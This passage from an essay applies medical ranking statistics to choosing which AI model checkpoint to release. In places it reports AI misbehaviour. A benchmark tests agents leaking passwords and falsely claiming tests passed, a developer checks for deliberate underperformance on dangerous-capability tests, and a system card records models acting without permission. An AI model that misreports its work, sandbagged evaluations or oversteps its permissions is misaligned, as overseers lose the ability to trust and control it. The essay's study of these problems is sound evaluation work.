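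The most extreme real example comes from *The complexity underlying treatment rankings* (Chiocchia, White and Salanti, 2022). In a network of nine treatments for high blood pressure, "conventional therapy" was the most likely to be best but ranked sixth by SUCRA. It was a poorly defined category that appeared in a single trial. According to the paper, such disagreements are rare and arise mainly when some estimates are much more precise than others.

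That condition is easier to avoid in a safety test than in medicine, because doctors can't rerun decades of trials, but a developer can usually give every serious candidate the same prompts. C leads only because the team ran out of time to do that. If all the candidates have equal standard errors and equal covariances after such a test, the one with the highest score also has the highest probability of being safest.

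### Near-duplicates split the probability

C's lead also depends on B being on the list. If the team drops B, A moves ahead:

| Candidates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| A and C only | 59% | – | 41% |

When B is dropped, most of its probability of being safest goes to A, because in most of the cases where B is safest, C does badly and A comes second. Dropping B changes whether A or C is more likely to be safest, even though it gives no new information about either.

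This matters because the list of checkpoints is fairly arbitrary. A team that saves the weights twice as often gets twice as many candidates from the same stretch of training, and each one's probability of being safest falls. In the earlier case of nine checkpoints like A, C has a 27% probability of being safest and each of the others has 8%. There is a 73% chance that one of the other nine is safest, but a reader could easily take C's lead over each of them as strong evidence in its favour.

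Some models of choice rule out such reversals by assumption. Evrenoglou and colleagues assume the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the comparison between two treatments doesn't depend on which others are available. In the simplest such model, without ties, C's 41% chance against each rival would imply a 25% chance of being the safest of the three, and A would stay ahead of C whether or not B was present. But that model doesn't account for the widths of the curves. If the Gaussian estimates are right, C does have a 35% chance of being safer than both A and B, so the reversal comes from asking which model is safest and not from an error in the calculation.

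To deal with splitting, a team can report the combined probability of similar checkpoints, which gives a 65% chance that the safest is either A or B. Or it can report each candidate's chance of being within, say, one point of the safest. Two near-duplicates can both meet that condition, so they don't have to split the probability. By this measure A and B have 54% each and C has 45%, which puts C last again. The one-point margin is a judgement about what difference matters, and the team should set it before seeing the scores.

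SUCRA also depends on which models are on the list. Adding two very unsafe checkpoints that always rank last would raise A's value from 0.55 to 0.77 and C's from 0.41 to 0.70, because each would rank above two more models. Only a direct comparison, such as A's 59% chance of being safer than C, stays the same regardless of which other models are listed.

### Different questions, different winners

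Georgia Salanti, who helped introduce SUCRA, and several colleagues have replied to critics of treatment rankings. According to Evrenoglou and colleagues, they argue that the problem is how people use and interpret the measures, since each is based on a different meaning of "best". Chiocchia and colleagues, who include Salanti, add that no measure is a gold standard for judging the others, so a disagreement between two measures doesn't make either one unreliable.

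The three checkpoints fit this argument well:

| Question | Measure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which is most likely to be the safest? | Probability of being safest | C, 35% |
| Which beats the largest share of its rivals on average? | SUCRA or P-score | A and B, 0.55 |
| Which ranks can't the test rule out? | Rank interval | 1 to 3 for all |
| Which is most likely to be within one point of the safest? | Probability of being near the best | A and B, 54% |
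| Which complete order is most likely? | Probability of each order | A, B, C or B, A, C, 27% each |

The last measure is the probability of every possible order, which Papakonstantinou, Salanti and colleagues (2022) simulate in *Answering complex hierarchy questions in network meta-analysis*. Its result is the oddest here, with C the most likely to be first but last in both of the most likely orders. This is consistent because the cases in which C comes first are split between two orders, each with a probability of about 18%.

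I think the reply successfully defends the mathematics but doesn't solve the practical problem. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that about half of published network meta-analyses include a hierarchy, and that the hierarchy rarely relates to a clinical decision. Readers who see a column headed "probability of being best" will naturally treat it as advice. Chiocchia and colleagues themselves doubt that "which treatment is most likely to be the very best?" is the relevant question for patients. They want researchers to state their question in the protocol, before the analysis, and to show the size of the differences alongside any ranking.

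The same doubt applies to checkpoints, because the probability of being safest doesn't measure the size of the gaps between them. SUCRA doesn't either, and a checkpoint also scores higher on SUCRA for beating candidates the team would never release.

### First-place probabilities in two model evaluations

Two evaluations from 2026 print how often each leading model came first when the researchers redrew the test. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, the coding study whose first-place probabilities came up earlier, also gives rank intervals and top-three probabilities. These are the top four of its 16 models:

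| Model | Score | 95% rank interval | First place | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 1 to 3 | 57% | 98% |
| o4-mini | 86.1% | 1 to 3 | 35% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0% | 1 to 4 | 11% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 2 to 4 | 1% | 21% |

A reader who had only the confidence intervals for the top three scores, each about 12 points wide, could say little more than that they overlap. The first-place column shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most likely to be the safest, but that there is a good chance it isn't. The top-three column shows that the first two models are almost certain to be among the three safest, which matters to someone who would be happy with any of those three.

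For the other 12 models, the first-place probability rounds to 0.00, so only the rank intervals are useful. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* finds that Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model whose interval contains a single rank, 14th, which would be useful to a reader choosing among cheap models.

The other evaluation, *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has a clear winner. It turns records of real AI agents at work into 107 small benchmarks of undesirable behaviour, such as leaking passwords or claiming that tests had passed when nobody had run them. Each test case stops just before the original agent misbehaved, and the model under test must produce the next step. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate of the nine models, at 33.5%, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 29.3%. Opus came first in 99.9% of 5,000 resamples of the 107 benchmarks.

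In the table of scores, the 95% confidence intervals are 28.7% to 38.2% for Opus and 24.8% to 34.0% for DeepSeek, which overlap by more than five points. Someone who treated the two errors as independent would calculate about an 89% chance that Opus is better. But both models faced the same benchmarks, and hard ones lowered both scores. The interval for the gap between the models is 1.7 to 6.6 points, so the lead is much more secure than the separate intervals suggest. Readers could not have worked out the first-place probability here from the scores and their errors, because it includes the covariance.

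Min and colleagues also use rank intervals to divide the models into three groups: Opus alone, four models with ranks between 2 and 5, and four with ranks between 6 and 9. The groups are useful because the resampling result for first place does not describe the order below Opus. Within each of the two lower groups, the differences between adjacent models are not significant.

The 99.9% figure applies only to the average over these 107 benchmarks, with equal weight on each. On a group of tests that required the model to apply a fix given in an error message, Kimi-K3 passed 57.8% of the time and Opus only 27.8%. GPT-5.6-Sol was fifth overall but led in 8 of the 28 families of behaviour. The figure also leaves out errors by the three AI judges, one of which was Opus itself, although Opus still came first when Min and colleagues removed it from the panel to check for this problem. Opus also failed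 about two thirds of the tests.

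## Deciding which checkpoint to deploy

Of the three checkpoints, C has the highest probability of being the safest, but A and B have higher scores, and the rank intervals don't rule any of them out. The team can release only one, so it has to decide how bad each possible mistake would be.

### The cost of a wrong choice

A loss function measures how bad each choice would be in each possible state of the world. The team uses its Gaussian estimates to compute the expected loss of releasing each checkpoint, then releases the one with the lowest expected loss.

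The simplest loss function is 0 if the team releases the safest checkpoint and 1 if it releases any other. The average loss from releasing checkpoint $i$ is then $1 - p_i$, which the team minimizes by releasing C, the checkpoint most likely to be the safest. This loss function would suit someone betting on which checkpoint is the safest, but it rarely suits a developer, because it treats a model that is 0.01 points less safe than the best as no better than one that is 10 points less safe.

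For most releases, the cost grows with the number of unsafe answers. If a model will answer a million prompts of the kind in the test, each lost point of safety means 10,000 more unsafe answers. The average cost is then proportional to the expected shortfall in safety:

$$S_i = \mathrm{E}\big[\max_j \theta_j\big] - m_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the posterior mean. The expected maximum is the same whichever checkpoint the team releases, so the highest posterior mean always gives the smallest shortfall. The standard errors and covariances affect the size of the shortfall but not the choice. Under a flat prior the expected maximum is 81.56%, so the shortfall is about 1.6 points for A and B and 2.6 points for C.

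C does worse than A because it is further behind the safest model when it is not the safest itself. The average gap in those cases is 4.0 points for C and 2.3 points for A.

With a proportional loss and a flat prior, ranking the checkpoints by score gives the right choice. Under a more realistic prior, the ranking can give the wrong choice, because shrinkage can change the order of the scores. With the prior used earlier for checkpoints from one training run, all three shortfalls are about 0.7 points, so it hardly matters which checkpoint the team releases.

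Allowing for an independent systematic error of 3 points in each checkpoint's score lowered the probability that D is safer than E from 89% to 59%. But D still has the higher mean, so a team should still release D if its loss from a wrong choice is proportional to the difference in safety. The choice changes only if the team has reason to think the error favours D.

Costs can also rise faster than in proportion, for instance if one very bad release would cost a company its customers' trust. Suppose the cost grows with the square of the unsafe share. Its average is then

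$$(100 - m_i)^2 + \sigma_i^2,$$

so uncertainty counts against a candidate. The penalty is small here. C would need a score of 80.4% to match A's 80.0%.

### A minimum level of safety

Some developers may care mainly about staying above a floor, perhaps one set by a contract or an internal policy. They should compare each candidate's chance of being below it. If the floor is 75%, that chance is 16% for C and less than one in a million for A.

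| What the team wants to avoid | Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the safest checkpoint | Probability of not being safest | 68% | 68% | 65% |
| Losing safety | Expected shortfall | 1.6 points | 1.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Falling below 75% | Probability of being below 75% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 16% |

A floor works against uncertain candidates only if it is low enough. Once the floor passes 80.3%, C becomes a better choice than A. At 82%, for example, A would fail with a probability of 98%, and C with a probability of 77%. A team in that position should probably release none of the three.

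A floor also doesn't account for how far above it a candidate is likely to be. Ades, Davies and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis* with three invented treatments, whose expected benefits are 1, 2 and 3. The smallest benefit is practically certain, and the other two have standard deviations of half their size. Ranking the treatments by their chance of any benefit puts the weakest first, because its chance is almost 100% and each of the others has a 97.7% chance, although few patients would want the weakest treatment for that small gain in certainty.

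### Loss-adjusted expected value

Ades and colleagues propose a measure that reflects both the size of the benefit and the risk of a loss. It starts from a reference, which for a developer could be the model that users have now. Let $\Delta_i$ be the true safety of candidate $i$ minus that of the reference. The loss-adjusted expected value is

$$\mathrm{LaEV}_i = \mathrm{E}[\Delta_i] - \mathrm{E}[\max(0, -\Delta_i)].$$

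The subtracted term is the expected loss from switching, which counts only the cases where the candidate is worse than the reference. If $\Delta_i$ is Gaussian with mean $d$ and standard deviation $s$, this loss is $s\,\varphi(d/s) - d\,\Phi(-d/s)$.

Suppose the current model's safety is known to be 78%. A is two points better on average, and its expected loss is 0.01 points, so its adjusted value is 1.99. C is one point better on average, but its expected loss is 1.17 points. Its adjusted value is −0.17, so the team should keep the current model rather than switch to C.

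Equivalently, the formula weights each point lost twice as much as each point gained. Ades and colleagues derive it from Bayesian decision theory and value it because it needs no arbitrary probability cutoff. But the factor of two is itself a choice, and a developer who thinks that making users less safe is five times as bad as failing to make them safer could multiply the expected loss by four.

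The full rule has two stages. A candidate must have an adjusted value of at least zero, and it must also be close enough to the best candidate. If $D_i$ is the best candidate's lead over candidate $i$, and $T$ is the largest gap that doesn't matter, the second condition is

$$\mathrm{E}[D_i] + \mathrm{E}[\max(0, D_i - T)] \le T.$$

With A as the best candidate and a margin of 1.5 points, B's adjusted gap is 0.1 points and C's is 2.4, so the list includes only A and B. Without the adjustment, it would also include C, because C's expected gap is one point.

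To compare the measure with others, Ades and colleagues ranked 25 hypothetical treatments, which covered every combination of five means, from 1.1 to 1.5, and five standard deviations, from 1 to 5. A valid ranking had to put the higher mean first when two standard deviations were equal, and the lower standard deviation first when two means were equal. The loss-adjusted value passed this test, but the probability of being best and SUCRA failed it. The chance of exceeding a threshold passed when the threshold was 0.6, below every mean, but failed at higher thresholds.

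Plain expected value also failed the test, because it ranks treatments with the same mean equally, however uncertain they are. The test therefore assumes risk aversion, since someone who cares only about the average result has no reason to prefer the more certain of two such treatments. The probability of being best fails more seriously, because it can rank a treatment higher for being more uncertain.

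### Ten analyses from clinical guidelines

Ades and colleagues also applied the rules to ten analyses behind guidelines from NICE, the body that advises the English health service on treatments. They included a rule from the GRADE Working Group, which develops standards for judging medical evidence. That rule keeps the treatments that beat the reference by a set margin with high probability, usually 97.5%. It then narrows the list by comparing them with one another in the same way. *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis* gives the number of treatments that each rule would recommend, including these:

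| Analysis | Options | Expected value | Loss-adjusted value | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking cessation | 14 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Moderate to severe acne | 27 | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| Social anxiety | 41 | 7 | 5 | 24 |
| Urinary incontinence | 14 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Joint replacement | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Across all ten analyses, a decision-maker using expected value would recommend 2 to 14 treatments, and one using the loss-adjusted value would recommend 2 to 11, with a median difference of two. The number of treatments GRADE recommended was much less predictable. In three analyses, including the one on joint replacement, GRADE recommended a treatment but left out the one with the highest expected value.

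Ades and colleagues then took the top treatments from each probability-based ranking, using the same number as they would recommend based on expected value. The treatments chosen by SUCRA matched those chosen by expected value in all ten analyses, but those chosen by the probability of being best matched in only five. For social anxiety, the top seven by probability of being best included the treatment that ranked 28th by expected value.

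The adjustment shortened the lists, but in all ten analyses the treatment with the highest expected value also had the highest loss-adjusted value. The adjustment may therefore rarely matter to a developer that releases a single checkpoint, except when a leading candidate has had as little testing as C.

### Whether to be risk-averse

In health economics, the usual argument for ignoring uncertainty is that a national agency makes many decisions, so its good and bad luck average out. Ades and colleagues give several reasons for caution in other settings. A patient usually makes a given decision only once. An institution may also have reason to avoid risk if individuals bear the costs and can't pass them on. Studies find that patients and doctors tend to avoid risk in medical decisions. Penalising uncertain treatments might also encourage companies to produce better evidence.

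They also describe evidence against a general rule. People in poor health are often willing to gamble, and Ades and colleagues accept that their measure may not suit life-threatening conditions. NICE is inconsistent in its manual, where it generally wants to pay less for uncertain treatments but allows a higher price for some rare-disease treatments where better evidence is unlikely to appear.

A developer makes only a few major releases a year, and a bad choice affects everyone who uses the model, so having millions of users doesn't average out the risk. This alone doesn't justify risk aversion. If each unsafe answer does about the same harm, two releases with the same expected number of unsafe answers have the same expected harm, even if the actual number is more uncertain for one of them. The case for risk aversion depends on harm growing faster than the number of unsafe answers, as when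 an attack becomes possible only once a model complies with several dangerous requests.

### Differences too small to matter

A team may not care which of two checkpoints is safer if they differ by less than a point or two. In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer used such a margin to work out how large a test should be. The team chooses a margin $\delta$ and a probability, such as 95%. Bechhofer's method gives the number of prompts needed for the safest candidate to get the top score with at least that probability, provided it leads all the others by at least $\delta$.

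The hardest case is the one where every rival is exactly $\delta$ behind. With $k$ candidates, $n$ separate prompts for each, and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for a single result, the probability of a correct selection is then

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi\!\left(x + \frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right)^{k-1} \varphi(x)\,dx.$$

The team increases $n$ until this reaches 95%. For checkpoints that score around 80%, $\sigma$ is 40 points, which gives the following numbers of prompts per checkpoint:

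| Candidates | Margin | Separate prompts | Shared prompts, error correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 points | 2,200 | 430 |
| 3 | 2 points | 2,900 | 590 |
| 10 | 2 points | 4,700 | 930 |
| 10 | 1 point | 18,700 | 3,700 |

Going from two candidates to ten only about doubles the number of prompts needed, but halving the margin quadruples it. Using the same prompts for every candidate cuts the number needed by four fifths.

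If the best candidate's lead is smaller than $\delta$, the method is no longer guaranteed to find it, but it still has the same guaranteed probability of choosing a candidate within $\delta$ of the best. This second guarantee holds whatever the true gaps are, and it is more useful to most developers.

Bechhofer's guarantee helps a team plan a test, but it can't settle one that has already ended in a near tie. In the 1950s, the statistician Shanti Gupta proposed a rule that keeps every candidate whose score is within a certain distance of the top score, so the number kept depends on the data. The distance is large enough that the list contains the true best with at least 95% probability, even if all the candidates are nearly equal.

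Checkpoints D, E, F and G scored 80%, 79%, 78% and 76% on the same prompts. The standard error of the gap between any two was 0.81 points, so a checkpoint stays on the list if it is within 1.7 points of the top score. D and E stay, and F and G drop out. With a smaller test, F might have stayed as well. A long list means the test was too small to rule out many checkpoints.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* treats a ranking as an action with consequences and leaves two models unordered when the data can't separate them. This prevents people from acting on noise. But a team that has to release a model must still choose among the unordered ones, and if nothing else separates them, the natural choice is the one with the highest posterior mean.

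### Shortlists and further testing

The probability of being safest is the right measure for drawing up a shortlist. At most one candidate can be the safest, so the chance that a shortlist contains it is the sum of the probabilities of its members:

$$\Pr(\text{safest candidate in } E) = \sum_{i \in E} p_i.$$

The best shortlist of a given length therefore consists of the candidates with the highest probabilities. When Menet and colleagues tested this on their drug-screening example, choosing molecules by LITE's estimated probabilities was much more successful than choosing those with the highest expected values. It also did better than Thompson sampling, which fills the list with the winners of random draws.

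A shortlist of A and B has a 65% chance of containing the safest of the three checkpoints, while a shortlist of A and C has a 68% chance. The advantage of including C grows with more candidates. If the candidates were C and nine checkpoints with A's results, a shortlist of any two of the nine would have a 16% chance of containing the safest, while a shortlist of C and any one of the nine would have a 35% chance.

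C would be a poor choice for immediate release, but it belongs on the shortlist because the team can test it further and reject it if it is bad. Suppose more tests could reveal C's true safety exactly. The team would release C if its true safety were above 80% and A otherwise, which would raise the expected safety of the release from 80.0% to 81.2%. Learning A's true safety exactly would raise it only to 80.4%.

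Most of this gain comes from the first few hundred prompts:

| Additional prompts for C | Expected gain in the safety of the release |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 points |
| 300 | 1.0 points |
| 1,500 | 1.1 points |
| Unlimited | 1.2 points |

Testing A on 1,500 more prompts instead would gain only 0.3 points. These figures depend on the flat prior, which overstates the chance that C is excellent. Under the prior for similar checkpoints, even unlimited testing of C would gain only 0.4 points. That gain may still justify a few hours of computing time, since the released model could be in use for months.

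Menet and colleagues measure how evenly the probabilities are spread by their entropy, $H = \sum_i p_i \ln(1/p_i)$. It is zero when one candidate is certain to be the best and highest when all are equally likely to be. The number $e^H$ can be read as the effective number of contenders. It is almost exactly 3 for A, B and C, and about 1.5 for D, E, F and G. The Entropy Search method always runs the test with the largest expected reduction in entropy. In an experiment with 250 options, it ran faster and found better options when the probabilities were computed with LITE than when they were computed by simulation.

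High entropy is a reason to consider more testing, but it doesn't show that more testing would be worthwhile. Three checkpoints whose true safeties are known to within 0.1 points can each have a one-in-three chance of being the safest. The expected shortfall from choosing any of them is then less than 0.1 points, so finding the best isn't worth much effort. The smallest expected shortfall among the candidates is the most that further testing could gain on average, and is called the expected value of perfect information. For A, B and C, it is 1.6 points. A team can weigh that figure against the downsides of delay before deciding to run another test.

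### Replacing a checkpoint with its update

After picking a checkpoint, a team will often train it further and then have to decide whether the new version should replace the old one. Chen and Li (2026) designed an audit for this decision in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*.

The old version was chosen for its top score on a set of questions, so luck probably raised that score. Chen and Li point out that this puts the new version at a disadvantage, because it has to beat a score that is too high. Reusing the old results therefore makes a false improvement harder to certify. The usual advice is to discard the old results and test both versions on new questions, but this requires more model answers. With 256 new answers, a team gets 128 comparisons if it tests both versions, and 256 if it reuses the old results and runs only the new version on the old questions.

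The audit ignores questions on which both versions got the same result. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the new version got right and $c$ the number that only the old version did. If the versions were equally good, each of these disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. The audit therefore calculates

$$p = \frac{1}{2^{b+c}} \sum_{r=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{r}$$

and approves the update if $p$ is at most 5%. This is the one-sided version of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results.

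Chen and Li prove that if an update is no better than the old version, the audit approves it at most 5% of the time, even though the old version was chosen for its high score. The candidates' results on each question can depend on one another in any way. But the questions must be independent draws, the old version must have been the top scorer, and the team must have fixed the recipe for the update before seeing the scores. The last condition is a serious obstacle in safety work, because developers often study a model's failures on a test and then train it to avoid them.

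The audit can also stop early. A question that the old version got right can never count in favour of the new one, so the program can sometimes rule out approval before all the results are in.

For their main experiments, Chen and Li trained updates to two open models. Half of the updates used balanced training that should help, and the rest used training likely to cause forgetting or overfitting (learning a few examples too closely). One set of 48 updates was for sorting banking queries, and another set of 64 was for producing the right grammatical forms of words.

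| Policy | Banking accuracy | Grammar accuracy | Helpful updates approved | Harmful-type updates approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 73.6% | 57.5% | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| Always update | 62.2% | 60.1% | 56 of 56 | 56 of 56 |
| Audit with reused results | 79.0% | 62.0% | 48 of 56 | 1 of 56 |
| Audit with new questions | 78.8% | 62.3% | 49 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| Approve any higher score | 79.5% | 62.8% | 56 of 56 | 4 of 56 |

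The one update of the harmful type that passed the reuse audit improved accuracy by 1.9 points. Reusing old results was no more accurate than testing on new questions, but early stopping saved about twice as many model answers. In an earlier set of 112 updates that all helped, 88% passed the reuse audit and 77% passed the audit with new questions.

The rule that approved any update scoring higher than the old version had the highest accuracy, although it offered no guarantee. This is consistent with the expected shortfall. If gains and losses count equally, requiring strong evidence before every change means giving up many real improvements. The 5% limit makes sense only if replacing a good model with a worse one does much more harm than missing an improvement.

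The limit is strict, as checkpoints D and E show. Of the 1,000 prompts given to both, D alone was safe on 38 and E alone on 28. If D were an update of E, $p$ would be 13% and the audit would reject it, although under a flat prior D has an 89% probability of being safer. To pass, D would have to be the safe one on at least 41 of the 66 prompts where the two differ.

The experiments measured accuracy on tasks with one right answer, so they don't show how the audit would perform with an AI judge of safety. The guarantee also covers only one update. A team that audits 20 useless updates, each with a 5% chance of approval, has a 64% chance of approving at least one if the audits are independent.

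### What developers disclose

Large developers test several snapshots of a model before release. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI commentator thezvi quotes an example from that model's documentation. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final one, and looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. Pooling snapshots this way can reveal a problem that persists throughout training, but it doesn't measure which snapshot is safest.

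Passing a test is also weaker evidence if the test was used to guide training than if it played no part in it. nostalgebraist raises this objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* to the process behind Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. As nostalgebraist reads it, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots, used the results to guide training, and seems to have stopped when enough of the tests passed. If so, the released checkpoint passed those tests because Anthropic kept training until it did.

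Luck alone can produce part of this effect. Suppose a developer requires a score of 83% on 400 prompts, and every snapshot has a true safety of 80%. A single snapshot would pass about 7% of the time. If the developer tested 20 snapshots on separate prompts, at least one would pass 75% of the time. Training the model on the test results can raise the score further without making the model safer elsewhere.

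*Notes on Claude 4 system card* makes a related complaint about outside audits. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had examined an earlier version of the model. The paper expected a new audit of the release candidate after Anthropic had fixed the problems, but found no such results for the final version. If an audit finds mostly easy problems, fixing them doesn't show that the harder ones are gone. Similarly, if a checkpoint wins a comparison and then receives more training, its old score only measures the model as it was before that training.

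Published release decisions usually compare the model with a standard or with its predecessor. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as acting without permission when using a computer, but judged that none was large enough to affect its deployment assessment. This assessment is more like checking that a model meets a minimum standard than searching for the safest candidate.

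Uncertainty can also change such a judgement. In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as low, where it had previously said very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents involving models in cybersecurity tests. A purely comparative probability would not capture this, because extra doubt about every candidate can make all of them riskier to release without changing their order.

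A developer can always release none of the candidates, or release one to only a few users. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

### Safety and usefulness together

A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on many safety tests, but nobody would use it. Developers therefore accept some risk in return for usefulness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as the most capable Sonnet so far and rates its alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. If the only aim were to release the safest model, greater capability could not justify the added risk.

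Suppose that A completes 60% of users' tasks, B 64% and C 70%. B is a better choice than A because it is more useful and their safety scores are equal. C is six points more useful than B but, on average, one point less safe, so the team should release B if it would give up more than six points of usefulness for a point of safety. Otherwise it should release C, as long as the harm is proportional to the safety lost and the 16% chance that C's safety is below 75% is acceptable.

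Health economists face the same problem when an effective drug is expensive. They convert the health benefit into money and subtract the cost to get the net benefit. *Decision Rules for Multi-Treatment Recommendations Based on Net Monetary Benefit* (Wang, Davies and colleagues, November 2026) applied the loss-adjusted rule to net benefit. In a hypothetical example and three cost-effectiveness models, the rule recommended either the same treatments as expected value or fewer. However, the results were sensitive to the smallest difference in net benefit that the researchers treated as important.

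An exchange rate between safety and usefulness would be at least as controversial as a price on health. A simpler approach is to choose the most useful checkpoint among those that are safe enough. The team could require at most a 5% chance of falling below the floor and an expected safety within 1.5 points of the best. A and B would qualify, C would fail the first condition, and the team would release B. The team should set both limits before it sees how useful each checkpoint is, or it may be tempted to adjust them until its favourite qualifies.

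Sometimes the developer can deploy more than one model. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* considers systems that send each prompt to the model best suited to it. In the earlier example, where D scored 84% on fraud and E scored 78% on weapons, sending each kind of prompt to the better model would give an average of 81%, one point more than D alone. The system would have to recognise the two kinds of prompt reliably, and the developer would have to maintain and monitor both models.
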